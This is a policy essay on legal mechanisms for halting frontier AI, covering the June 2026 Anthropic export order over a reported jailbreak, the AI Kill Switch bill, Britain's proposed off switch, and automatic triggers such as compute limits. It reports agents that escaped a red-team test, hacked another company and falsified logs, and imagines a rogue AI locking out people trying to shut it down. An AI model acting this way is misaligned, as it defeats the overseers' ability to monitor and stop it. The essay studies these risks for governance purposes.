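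Judges can review a declaration more closely when the law sets precise conditions for it. The Canadian appeal court accepted that the cabinet deserved a great deal of deference in deciding whether to use its powers, but not on whether it had met the Act's objective conditions. For example, the court refused to count economic disruption as "serious violence". An AI clause that required "a grave risk from advanced AI" would encourage judges to defer to the government. If the clause instead required a model to have completed a specified kind of research without help, judges would have a question of fact to decide, and an independent testing body could help them answer it.

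This problem remains even if the halt lapses unless someone confirms it. That rule protects against a reviewer who does nothing, but a judge who is afraid to refuse will confirm the halt.

Even a bold reviewer needs evidence, and governments control much of it. Canada's inquiry saw the material the cabinet had considered only because the government agreed to disclose it, the fourth such disclosure since the country's founding in 1867. Rouleau recommended making disclosure compulsory. In its reply, the Government of Canada declined to bind its successors and left the choice to whichever government declares the next emergency, even if a minister in that government has something to hide.

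AI cases involve trade secrets and dangerous technical details as well as the usual claims of secrecy. The American surveillance court protects secret evidence by hearing the government in private, without the target, which leaves nobody to argue the other side. A halted AI company, unlike a surveillance target, can take part in a closed hearing without learning much that is new, because it already knows what its own model did. But if the evidence came from a competitor's model, the company would need an independent lawyer with clearance to see it.

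Reviewers can also hold missing evidence against the declarer, as the Canadian appeal court did. This gives an honest minister a reason to keep good records from the start. It would work badly if the minister could submit documents written later, so the clause should require the minister to send a copy of the evidence outside the ministry on the day of the declaration.

### What an adverse finding costs

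The Canadian rulings came after the emergency measures had ended, and the ministers responsible have faced no legal penalty. The Act provides for compensation, but from public funds. In South Korea, by contrast, the Assembly impeached Yoon later that month, and the Constitutional Court removed him from office in April 2025. But that outcome depended on a large majority of legislators and a court willing to act, and a popular president with a loyal majority would have had less to fear.

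The American surveillance rule is more modest and probably more useful as a model. If the judge refuses an order, officials lose most of the benefit of having acted first, whether or not they acted in good faith. The rule also avoids harsh penalties, which would mostly fall on honest declarers.

An AI clause could follow the same principle. After an adverse finding, the halt would end and the government would compensate the companies. If the state's own AI project had kept running, it would have to stop for as long as the others had. The minister could not declare again on the same evidence without prior approval. Only people who had hidden or falsified evidence would be punished.

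The prospect of paying billions in compensation for mistakenly halting twenty companies may make a minister wait too long, especially if the danger is uncertain. Paying from a fund that the industry finances would reduce the minister's fear of the cost. Companies that had withheld information could lose their claim.

### When the reviewer needs months

A rule that ends an emergency measure unless a reviewer approves it protects against a lazy or intimidated reviewer, but it can also end a justified halt because the evidence takes too long to check. The 44-day check of the July break-in would barely have met the FRONTIER Act's 45-day limit on provisional orders, and a slightly harder case would have exceeded it.

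If a halt continues until someone rejects it, as a shutdown order would under the Kill Switch bill, a minister who wants it to stay in force can gain by keeping the reviewer short of staff and documents. This is a worse flaw than the one created by letting the halt lapse by default. In that case, an AI developer could gain by handing over its records slowly and waiting for the halt to run out.

If a review is late, the law could make whether the halt continues depend on who caused the delay. Each day that a company withheld records would add a day to its halt, and if the ministry withheld them, the halt would end at once. A judge would have to rule on who was at fault, but could do so in an afternoon from a log of requests and replies. The extra days would need a limit, or a dispute over documents could make a temporary halt indefinite.

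Review can also happen in two stages. In the first week, a judge would check the papers and decide whether the evidence could justify a halt, much as judges do in American surveillance cases. The testing institute would then have until day 45 to verify the evidence. A minister with no basis for a halt would probably lose in the first week, and a difficult case would get more time.

A lapse would be less dangerous than it sounds if the halt had stopped the feedback loop. Suppose two weeks remained when the minister declared an emergency, and the halt took one of them to carry out. Companies that resumed on day 45 would have roughly a week left, just enough for a second halt if the institute found new evidence at once. But if the halt covered only training, companies could keep improving their models in other ways, and that week might be gone by then. A complete first halt and a quick review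 therefore matter more in a faster takeoff.

### A company, a government or an international body

An AI company will usually see the danger first, and it can stop its own work without waiting for a new law. Anthropic did something similar on a small scale when it delayed training its next model in November 2026. But a company also has reasons not to raise an alarm, because doing so could frighten investors and customers. Governments can have the same problem. Just Security argues that President Trump put off declaring emergencies over COVID-19 because he feared markets would react badly.

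A company should have no power to declare an emergency that binds others, because it could use a false alarm to stop its rivals. Letting a company suspend its own safety rules by declaring a competitor dangerous would be just as risky. It would be better to give companies a duty to stop the work in question, preserve the records and tell the government within hours.

An international body would have less to gain than a national government from taking control of a country's AI industry, and a halt in only one country lets foreign developers continue. But the World Health Organization, the closest precedent, was slow to declare an emergency over Ebola and could only recommend measures. An AI body with binding powers would need a treaty and a court or assembly able to overrule it, and neither exists. Foreign experts might still be useful as reviewers because they owe nothing to the minister.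 They would need screening, since some would come from countries whose companies benefit from the halt.

That leaves national governments as the most practical bodies to declare a compulsory halt. They can enforce one across all companies, and courts and legislatures already have some power over them. They also have the most to gain from abusing the power, so it matters which official holds it. A minister who runs a state AI project should not be able to halt its competitors. A cabinet decision, as in Canada, involves more people, but they usually belong to the same party and will share the blame if the decision was wrong.

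An emergency halt can begin with an official who lacks the power to halt a whole industry. A resident inspector could have authority to stop one training run for three days, and the minister would need the evidence from those three days to extend the halt or apply it to other companies. The inspector's power would be too limited to be worth seizing, but it would let the person closest to the danger act within minutes.

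## Orders to shut down AI models in 2026

The US government has already acted on a warning about AI before any independent check, and it scheduled none for afterwards. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its two newest models, and that night the company switched both models off for everyone.

### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic had launched the models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, three days earlier (Maldonado, *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*, 2026). The two were versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for the public and had safeguards that passed questions about hacking or biology to a different model. Mythos 5 lacked some of those safeguards, and Anthropic planned to give it only to invited organisations that work on cybersecurity.

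The warning came from other companies. Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, reportedly told the government about a *jailbreak*, a way of prompting Fable 5 that gets around its safeguards. At least five more companies contacted senior officials on the Thursday evening and Friday morning, according to The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown*.

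Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. Axios's *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source at Anthropic who said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. The caller mentioned a "national security threat" but gave no details. The formal letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable 5.

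The order required Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to a foreign national anywhere in the world, with criminal and civil penalties for disobeying, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models*. The requirement covered foreign nationals on Anthropic's own staff. The order was narrower than a shutdown, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

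The government eased its controls in two steps. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" (Wingrove and Metz, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, 2026). More than 100 American companies and federal agencies got access, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). On 30 June the government lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

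### Two accounts of the jailbreak

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave the administration's account in a post on X the day after the order. He said a trusted partner of both sides had found the jailbreak, and that the administration had asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix it or withdraw the model. Amodei refused, so the administration reluctantly imposed the controls, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). Rozenshtein quotes another part of the post, in which Sacks said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon".

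Anthropic described a much smaller problem in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said the government had offered only verbal evidence of a technique that amounted to asking the model to read code and fix the flaws. According to the statement, the technique had turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic, the US government, Britain's AISI and others had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before the launch. None had found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities, though Anthropic conceded that someone probably would.

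Katie Moussouris, a cybersecurity expert who read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, called the government's response wildly disproportionate, according to The Decoder. Moussouris thought Amazon had flagged a way of prompting that defenders use.

Both sides agree that Anthropic declined to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. The main factual dispute is whether the jailbreak gave attackers anything new. An independent laboratory could have tested that by sending the same requests to Fable 5 and to models already on the market. A well-prepared verifier that needed ten days would have reported by 22 June, while Fable 5 was still off.

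Some critics suspected a political motive. Earlier in the year, the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the department use Claude for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Rozenshtein notes that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order, and that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities. This doesn't prove bad faith, and Amazon's warning is somewhat more credible because Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, stood to lose money if the company's best models went offline.

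### An export law applied to a chatbot

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice that a specific company now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. It had often used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. It had never used one this broadly, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*.

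Bloomberg obtained the letter and published it on 16 June. In it, Commerce cited a rule about military-intelligence uses by certain countries, including Russia and China, but the order covered all foreign nationals and did not identify any such use. Commerce also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that under either provision, Commerce would have to show that using a model counts as exporting it. Giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export, but only if someone "releases" the technology. People who use Fable 5 over the internet see its answers but not its weights, the numbers that make up the model. Commerce said in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release. Commerce might reply that a foreign laboratory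 can copy much of a model's ability by training another model on its answers. *Is Access to Fable an Export?* still calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat an exchange with a chatbot as a release. Rozenshtein had suggested that individual answers might count as controlled technology, but the order targeted the models themselves.

On 18 June four members of Congress sent Lutnick twelve questions in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026). The four included Obernolte and Lieu, who introduced the FRONTIER Act and the Kill Switch bill the following month. The members asked for the technical evaluations behind the order, the results of applying the same standard to other models, and the criteria for restoring access. They also asked who would decide to restore access, and whether Commerce had followed the consultation and public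 notice process in the law it cited. None of this was public when they wrote. According to Wingrove and Metz, it was still unclear on 27 June what Anthropic had done to satisfy the government.

### A fast order with no set end

About a day passed between the first warnings and the shutdown, and less than five hours between the letter and the loss of access. This was much faster than the week allowed for a halt in the earlier examples, mainly because a company can cut off its customers' access centrally.

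This speed would have been of limited use in a fast takeoff. The order did not stop Anthropic from training new models, and its American employees could apparently have kept using Mythos 5 for AI research. Rozenshtein points out that a ban on foreign staff could also lock out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

The government did not have to get independent confirmation of the danger, even after the models were off. That is a better criticism than the one from the think tank CEPA, which complains that the government disabled a model within 24 hours of a corporate complaint, although it had reviewed and cleared that model before launch. A jailbreak found after launch is new evidence, and an earlier clearance should not stop officials from acting on it.

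The order also had no end date. Sacks said the administration wanted to lift it once Anthropic had patched the jailbreak, according to *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak* in Tom's Hardware. The government would decide whether a patch was good enough. Anthropic doubted that any developer could prevent every jailbreak, so the ban might never have ended if officials had demanded perfect safeguards.

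The ban ended quickly, probably because both sides wanted it to. A long ban could have shaken confidence in the American AI industry, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. The 45-day limit in the FRONTIER Act would have made no difference, since it would not have expired until 27 July.

The controls had no end date, which gave the government bargaining power. Around the time they ended, Anthropic promised to let federal authorities test new models before release and to set up research teams to work on the government's concerns, according to Bove. Congress had not required these measures, though they may be sensible. OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 that month at the administration's request. It may have complied without an order because of what had happened to Anthropic.

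Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* criticises the administration for choosing "the fastest and least answerable instrument it had" ten days after adopting a voluntary framework for reviewing models. Legion Legaltech sued over the controls on 23 June, but the government lifted them a week later. Even a short order can do harm that a court cannot reverse. Fortune's *Anthropic Fable and Mythos are restored* (2026) judges that lifting the controls could not undo the damage they had done.

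### What would trigger the AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the Kill Switch bill on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in. Congress had not yet agreed on a federal framework for AI, as Roll Call noted in *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026). *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) presents the bill as a response to both the break-in and the "awkward" use of export law in June. The sponsors want clear legal authority for a shutdown. They also want the largest developers to keep a working off switch, which no law now requires.

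Lieu's office published a draft of the bill dated 13 July. The introduced version, H.R. 9917, has the same official title, and Broadband Breakfast's description of it matches the draft on size thresholds, the reporting deadline, penalties and the exclusion for testing. The finer details below, including those on appeals, come from the draft.

Under the bill, the Secretary of Homeland Security may issue an emergency order after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. Covered incidents include interference with a shutdown, unintended conduct that kills ten people or does $100 million in economic damage, and a system's concealment of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism. They also include a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

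The loss-of-control category is very broad. Its examples include a system that alters a safety restriction without permission, so a coding agent that switched off a safety check to finish a job sooner might qualify, even if it harmed nobody. A Secretary who wanted to act against a particular company might therefore find grounds quickly.

The trigger is also too narrow for a fast takeoff, because an incident must already have happened. If a lab told the government that its newest model was doing nearly all the lab's research and that progress had sped up fivefold, the Secretary could not order a halt on that basis alone.

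Brad Carson, the president of ARI and a prominent supporter, described a wider power than the one in the draft. He said in the sponsors' announcement that the government could act when a deployed system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm". In the draft, evidence of a "credible risk" matters only to the technical rules that the Secretary must consider writing for companies, and is not enough for an emergency order.

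The bill probably wouldn't have authorised the June shutdown either, although the sponsors say it addresses the problems from that case. A jailbreak that harmed nobody and did not interfere with a shutdown is hard to fit into any of the four categories.

New models could also fall outside the bill because a company must have earned $500 million from a system in the previous calendar year. Fable 5, launched in June 2026, had earned nothing in 2025, though a court might count revenue from earlier Claude models. The Secretary must update the definitions of covered companies and systems every year and could use that power to close the gap. But the Secretary would then both declare emergencies and decide which companies they could affect. The Secretary has no similar power to redefine an incident, so a capability jump would still not trigger the emergency powers.

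Companies have 15 days to report an incident after learning of it. A company that learned of an incident two weeks before the point of no return could therefore report it a day too late without breaking the law.

### Would the Hugging Face break-in count?

The July break-in began during a test, and the bill excludes anything that happens within "red-teaming or other structured testing". *Red-teaming* means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. The exclusion has a good purpose, because companies would have a reason to test less if they risked a shutdown order whenever a test revealed bad behaviour.

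OpenAI could argue that its agents were taking a security test throughout, so the exclusion covered everything they did. The government could reply that the draft bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and that the environment was no longer controlled once the agents reached the internet. That is the more natural reading of "red-teaming", but OpenAI would still have a reasonable argument because the bill does not define "other structured testing".

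If the exclusion did not apply, the break-in could qualify even without $100 million in damage, because investigators later found that some agents had falsified their logs, which looks like concealment from a monitoring mechanism. But the bill covers only systems that a company makes available to others, and the break-in involved a model that OpenAI had not released, according to Roll Call reporting cited by Broadband Breakfast. The bill's sponsors may therefore have left out one of the two cases they wrote it to address. They could fix part of the problem by ending the exclusion as soon as a system gets into a computer outside the test.

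### Appeals, reports and an order without an expiry date

A company has 48 hours to petition against a shutdown order, and the petition goes to the Secretary, the same official who issued the order. Even if the company used all 48 hours, the Secretary would have either answered by day 7 or refused the petition by not responding.

Counting silence as refusal prevents the Secretary from leaving the request unanswered indefinitely, but it also lets the Secretary refuse without giving reasons, which would leave judges with less to examine. The draft sets no deadline for the federal appeals court to rule if the company takes the case there.

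The 60-day limit on going to court is especially troublesome because the order has no expiry date. An order justified on day 1 might be pointless by day 90, after the company had fixed the fault. By then, both deadlines for challenging the original order would have passed. The Secretary could lift the order, but the draft does not require the Secretary to review it.

The draft would require the Secretary to report to Congress on the incident, the reasons for finding that it occurred, the actions ordered and the company involved. It sets no deadline for the report and does not require Congress to vote. Companies' nonpublic submissions would be exempt from freedom of information laws, so the public might learn as little as it did in June.

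The draft requires a company under an order to preserve the model and its operating records and to confirm that it has complied. The Secretary must then verify compliance through an audit, an inspection or similar means. The draft does not require anyone to check the Secretary's finding that an incident occurred unless the company goes to court.

A company that defies an order faces a fine of up to $20 million a day, after notice and a chance for a hearing. For a company that earns the minimum $500 million a year from the system, the maximum fine is nearly 15 times the system's daily revenue. A company that earns $50 billion a year from a system takes in about $137 million a day, and might prefer to pay the fine and keep the system running. The Attorney General could also ask a court to intervene, but that would take time.

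At the end of November 2026, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. On 18 November, House Democrats had elected Lieu to chair their caucus, so he will join the party's House leadership in January. In August, Lieu said that the bill had to pass in 2026 because advanced models were already hacking other companies without authorisation (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). If the bill does not pass before this Congress ends in early January, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

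### Britain's proposed off switch

British MPs proposed a shutdown power before either American case. Alex Sobel, a Labour and Co-operative MP, proposed it as an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, with backing from ControlAI, a group that campaigns for stricter AI regulation. Eleven MPs supported the amendment, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose 'kill switch' to shut down rogue AI systems*.

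The amendment would let a government minister, the Secretary of State, shut down data centres or AI systems that posed a catastrophic risk to lives, essential services or national security. Data centre operators would have to install the necessary equipment and hold regular emergency exercises.

The trigger is a risk, so the minister would not have to wait for an incident. Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's chief executive, said the power would also help if the government had reason to believe that someone was developing superintelligent AI in Britain. This trigger suits a fast takeoff better than the American one does, but it also gives the minister more room to be wrong or dishonest.

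The minister would have to give operators as much notice as possible, so that they could challenge a shutdown in the High Court before losing access. Anthropic had little chance to argue its case beforehand in June. But if only days remained, the minister could say that no notice was possible, and operators would have to bring their challenge afterwards.

The amendment also covers restarting, which most AI laws cover poorly. After an incident, a data centre would have to reduce the risk and set up monitoring before it could resume work. A company would at least know roughly what it had to do, which Anthropic did not in June.

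The government never endorsed the amendment, and by September it had rejected calls for an AI kill switch, as Hale reports in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (2026). A British switch could not stop a superintelligence built in the United States, which is the objection in that headline, but the same objection would also apply to most national safety laws. Britain could still stop a dangerous system running in its own data centres.

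| | June order | AI Kill Switch Act | UK amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | US Commerce Secretary | US Homeland Security Secretary | UK Secretary of State |
| Trigger | A national security concern | An incident that has occurred | A catastrophic risk |
| Route to court | An ordinary lawsuit | Federal appeals court, within 60 days | High Court, beforehand if there is time |
| End | When the government is satisfied | No set date | After the operator reduces the risk and sets up monitoring |

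### Who should be able to switch off a model?

People could object to the June order and still support government control of AI. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* recounts that two days before the order, Amodei had called for compulsory testing by a qualified third party. The tests would cover four risks, including automated AI research. Amodei also thought the government should be able to block a model that the tests found unacceptably dangerous, with protection against political favouritism. In June, Anthropic complained that the government had used this kind of power without a fair process or solid technical facts.

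Klaassen and Frazier object that lawmakers have not settled who orders a shutdown or what it shuts off, and that it is dangerously unclear when one would be justified. The objection about who is in charge is weak against the Kill Switch bill, since the draft names the Secretary. The other two are stronger, because an order can go beyond the actions the bill lists, and the definition of losing control could cover anything from a minor malfunction to a catastrophe.

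Supporters answer that doing nothing is riskier. Mark Beall, head of the advocacy group AI Policy Network, compares shutdown systems to the brakes that let cars go fast. The sponsors also cite a poll in which 86% of voters supported requiring developers to keep a way to shut their systems down. The poll is good evidence that voters support the off switch, but it doesn't show whether they want the Secretary of Homeland Security to be able to use it without an independent check.

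A contributor to CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, warns that compulsory kill switches are backdoors that criminals or foreign governments would try to exploit. The contributor compares them to the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US government promoted in the 1990s and that let officials read messages. The concern would be very serious if officials could shut down a model remotely. But the Kill Switch bill requires companies to be able to stop their own systems, and Anthropic showed in June that it could already cut off its users within hours. New shutdown tools could still add weak points.

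In the Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), Derek Bambauer and Thinh Nguyen dismiss the scenarios behind the bill as science fiction, though OpenAI had disclosed nine days earlier that its agents had escaped a test and attacked another company. In their example, a rogue AI changes the passwords on its own servers and locks out the people trying to stop it. An order to the company would then achieve little, whichever official signed it.

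The government might try to cut the power instead. According to *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), neither federal nor state officials could do this both quickly and lawfully today. Officials might not know where the system was running, and would probably need a court order if the companies refused to help. Cutting the power might not stop the system anyway, because backup generators and batteries can take over. In two recent cases, data centres lost their connection to the grid and kept running on backup power. Colgan and colleagues criticise current proposals for concentrating on who should decide to stop an AI system and neglecting how anyone would do it.

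Refineries and chemical plants prepare for this problem before an emergency. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) describes their safety systems, which halt a process when they detect hazardous conditions.

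## Responses that start automatically

A pre-delegated automatic response is a legal measure authorized in advance so that nobody has to make a new decision during the crisis. It works like a refinery's safety system, which can shut a process down without a manager's permission.

The US government needed only about a day to get Anthropic's models switched off in June, so a minister who wants to act can already act quickly. An automatic rule therefore saves less time than it might seem to. It helps more when the person in charge is reluctant, perhaps because a halt would upset investors or voters.

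Some automatic responses are standing orders, which tell officials what to do when a specified condition holds. Others are legal consequences, which take effect unless someone votes to stop them. Machines carry out the rest. Involving fewer people reduces the risk that someone will delay a justified response, but it also leaves fewer people who can stop a mistaken one.

### Standing orders for nuclear war

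In May 1957 President Dwight Eisenhower authorised senior commanders to use nuclear weapons in some emergencies without asking first. *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001) describes the instructions that followed. They covered major attacks, such as a submarine firing missiles at the United States or a "major assault" in a foreign area occupied by large American forces. Commanders could act only if they lacked the time or means to consult higher authorities, and their authority lapsed once they could reach the president or a stand-in.

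Eisenhower reviewed the drafts of the instructions closely, because he didn't want anyone to assume the authority to use nuclear weapons "through accident or misinformation". He insisted that only six or seven top commanders read them. But the instructions did not distinguish nuclear attacks on forces abroad from conventional ones, apart from mentioning missiles. If a conventional invasion of West Germany had overwhelmed American troops there, the commander in Europe could have responded with nuclear weapons.

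The Strategic Air Command, which ran America's nuclear bombers and land-based missiles, had orders that set conditions on its commander's authority to respond to an attack. The public parts of the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC* refer to a nuclear attack that has "in fact occurred", which the command had to authenticate by procedures the president had approved. The command also had to be unable to reach the Joint Chiefs of Staff. No commander ever used the authority, so nobody knows how well these conditions would have worked.

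### The false alarms of 1979 and 1980

Milder standing orders have taken effect by mistake. On 9 November 1979, software that simulated a Soviet attack got into the live warning display at NORAD, the joint US–Canadian command that collects missile warnings. Ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, though the president was not aboard, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012).

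Another false alarm began at about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980. A display at the Strategic Air Command showed two missiles approaching, and the number soon jumped to 200. The standing rule was to alert bomber crews at any sign of a missile attack, because bombers on the ground have only minutes to escape. Within two minutes the command had ordered crews to start their engines, according to *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memorandum from US Defense Secretary Harold Brown to President Jimmy Carter. The alert lasted about half an hour. Investigators blamed a 46-cent chip, which had put random 2s into messages that should have contained only zeros.

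Officers at all the command posts decided within minutes that the warning was false, and no bomber left its parking place. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two US senators, gives the officers' reasons: no satellite or radar had detected a missile, the numbers followed no logical pattern, and different command posts were seeing different numbers.

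The officers were used to doubtful signals. Between January 1979 and June 1980 they held 147 conferences to evaluate possible threats to North America, on top of thousands of routine ones. They went on to a higher-level threat assessment only four times, and never reached the final stage, which brings in the president. If each of the 147 conferences had triggered an irreversible response, there would have been about two a week.

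In June 1980, human judgement kept a precaution from escalating, though it probably did not prevent a nuclear war, since launching an attack would have taken many more decisions by senior leaders. The officers may also have been lucky. According to the National Security Archive's summary of his argument, the political scientist Scott Sagan thinks they might have launched bombers, or worse, if the alarm had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a political crisis. Such a coincidence was plausible, because a real Soviet training launch had caused one of the four threat assessments less than three months earlier.

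The officers' judgement was useful because some sensor readings reached them without passing through the faulty computer. A minister who sees only the number that triggers an automatic halt would add little by approving the halt.

Brown's memorandum also describes an automatic safeguard that failed. After 3 June, engineers changed the software to catch the error, but it missed a similar error three days later, and crews started their engines again. The Strategic Air Command then changed its standing rule to require duty officers, under most conditions, to compare NORAD's data with the readings sent directly to them before alerting the crews.

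### Sanctions that returned without a vote

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lifted United Nations sanctions in exchange for limits on Iran's nuclear programme. Its drafters wanted the sanctions to return if Iran broke the deal, but Russia or China could have vetoed a resolution to restore them. The drafters avoided this by making the Security Council vote on whether to keep the sanctions lifted, so that a veto would restore them.

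Any participant in the deal could notify the Council of a serious breach (UN News, 2025). The Council then had 30 days to vote on a resolution to continue sanctions *relief*. If it failed, the old sanctions came back automatically. A Russian or Chinese veto could not help Iran under this procedure, which diplomats call "snapback".

France, Germany and the United Kingdom gave notice on 28 August 2025. The resolution to continue sanctions relief failed on 19 September, with four votes in favour, nine against and two abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. A last attempt to extend the deal failed by the same margin a week later, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*. The 30 days ended on 27 September, and the sanctions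 returned.

The trigger was much less automatic than the consequence. The British representative said the rule required only notice of an issue that a participant "believes constitutes significant non-performance". France pointed to years of IAEA reports that Iran had exceeded the deal's limits, but the European governments did not need the agency to confirm a breach before they started the countdown.

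The default restored the sanctions but could not make everyone enforce them. Russia, China and Iran argue that the sanctions did not lawfully return and that the Council's role ended when the 2015 resolution expired in October 2025 (Security Council Report, 2026). Some analysts had warned of such a challenge before the sanctions returned (Security Council Report, 2025). The National's *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (2026) reports that the committee is formally back but had no chair or panel of experts in September 2026.

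On 17 September 2026 the United States proposed extending the experts' mandate. Eleven members voted in favour, but Russia and China vetoed the proposal, according to Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026). The veto worked this time because monitoring needed a vote in favour. An automatic ban on AI training could fail the same way if the inspectors needed a new vote for their budget or mandate, so the law should start the inspections and the ban together.

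### Trading halts in China and the United States

Stock exchanges use *circuit breakers*, rules that automatically suspend trading when prices move too far. China introduced one in January 2016 and dropped it after four trading days. The American version stopped trading four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread, and regulators kept it.

| | China, January 2016 | United States, March 2020 |
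|---|---|---|
| Index | CSI 300 | S&P 500 |
| 15-minute halt | A move of 5% | A fall of 7%, and again at 13% |
| Halt for the rest of the day | A move of 7% | A fall of 20% |
| Days it stopped trading | 4 and 7 January | 9, 12, 16 and 18 March |

On 4 and 7 January 2016, Chinese shares fell 5%, trading stopped for 15 minutes, and prices fell to the 7% limit within minutes of reopening, which closed the market for the day. On 7 January, this happened less than half an hour after the market opened. Regulators suspended the rule that evening and blamed a "magnet effect". Once prices had fallen 5%, investors who wanted to sell that day rushed to do so before the 7% limit, which pushed prices down faster.

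The American thresholds were six points apart, and none of the four halts led to a second one on the same day. The wider gap probably helped, though the two markets also differ in who trades on them and how much experience those traders had with such rules. The halts did not end the fall in American prices, and on 16 March the S&P 500 closed about 12% down.

An automatic halt could speed up the work it is meant to stop, because AI companies might react to a threshold much as Chinese traders did. If a law halts training once a model reaches a certain score, a company just below that score has a reason to run its most ambitious experiments immediately.

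### Automatic responses for AI

Of the main designs for automatic responses to AI, only company safety frameworks are already in use. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes how they work. A developer says in advance which dangerous abilities it will test for, what level of ability counts as a threshold, and what it will do if a model reaches that level. In one Chinese framework, "yellow lines" call for extra protection and oversight, and crossing a "red line" can lead to restrictions on further development or release.

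These frameworks resemble standing orders, because the company's staff have to carry them out. California's SB 53 now gives some of them legal force by requiring large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. The EU's code of practice asks companies to define at least one tier of risk that no current model has reached, so that they plan for it in advance.

But the company usually writes the threshold, runs the tests and decides whether the model has passed it. The answer is not always clear, as METR's review of Anthropic's July models showed. If experts can disagree about whether a model has passed the threshold, the response isn't automatic, because someone has to settle the disagreement first.

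Limits on computing are easier to apply. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a treaty led by the United States and China. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants a global halt to the development of superintelligent AI. No government has adopted the draft, and they acknowledge that the political will for it does not exist yet.

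The draft would ban any training run that used more than 10²⁴ operations (basic arithmetic steps). Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, take around a week to perform 10²² operations. They would need almost two years to reach the 10²⁴ limit, and any larger cluster would have to be in a monitored facility.

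The earlier draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, lets a medium-sized training run go ahead if the agency neither responds nor asks for more time within 30 days. The later version requires written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors, so a run cannot start if either side does not respond. The later rule is safer if the inspectors are overwhelmed, but it also lets either country stop a run by doing nothing.

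The earlier draft also requires owners to switch off their AI chips if the agency cannot verify what the chips are doing. This gives companies a strong reason to help inspectors, since a company that obstructed them would lose the use of its own chips.

Chips could also enforce a halt themselves. Under a proposal called *offline licensing*, a chip would run for a limited time or number of operations and then stop unless its owner installed a new licence. A regulator could halt AI work by withholding licences, without sending anyone to the data centre. The technology is not ready yet. Scher and colleagues support developing tamper-resistant controls on chips, but they say current chips have limited security and warn that owners could refuse to update the software that controls the chips.

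Governments could build the infrastructure for a halt in advance and still let people decide whether to use it. MIRI's *Summary* of its research on AI governance calls this an "off switch" and warns that building it could take years. A disaster might persuade governments to use the switch, but MIRI points out that a catastrophe may come without any such warning.

### Indicators that go stale

An automatic halt is safe only if a stated indicator measures the danger and is hard to fake or avoid. The halt must also suit every case that triggers it, and people must be able to reverse it.

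The amount of training compute meets the first condition only roughly. Scher and colleagues would prefer to set limits on what a model can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. They describe their numbers as guesses.

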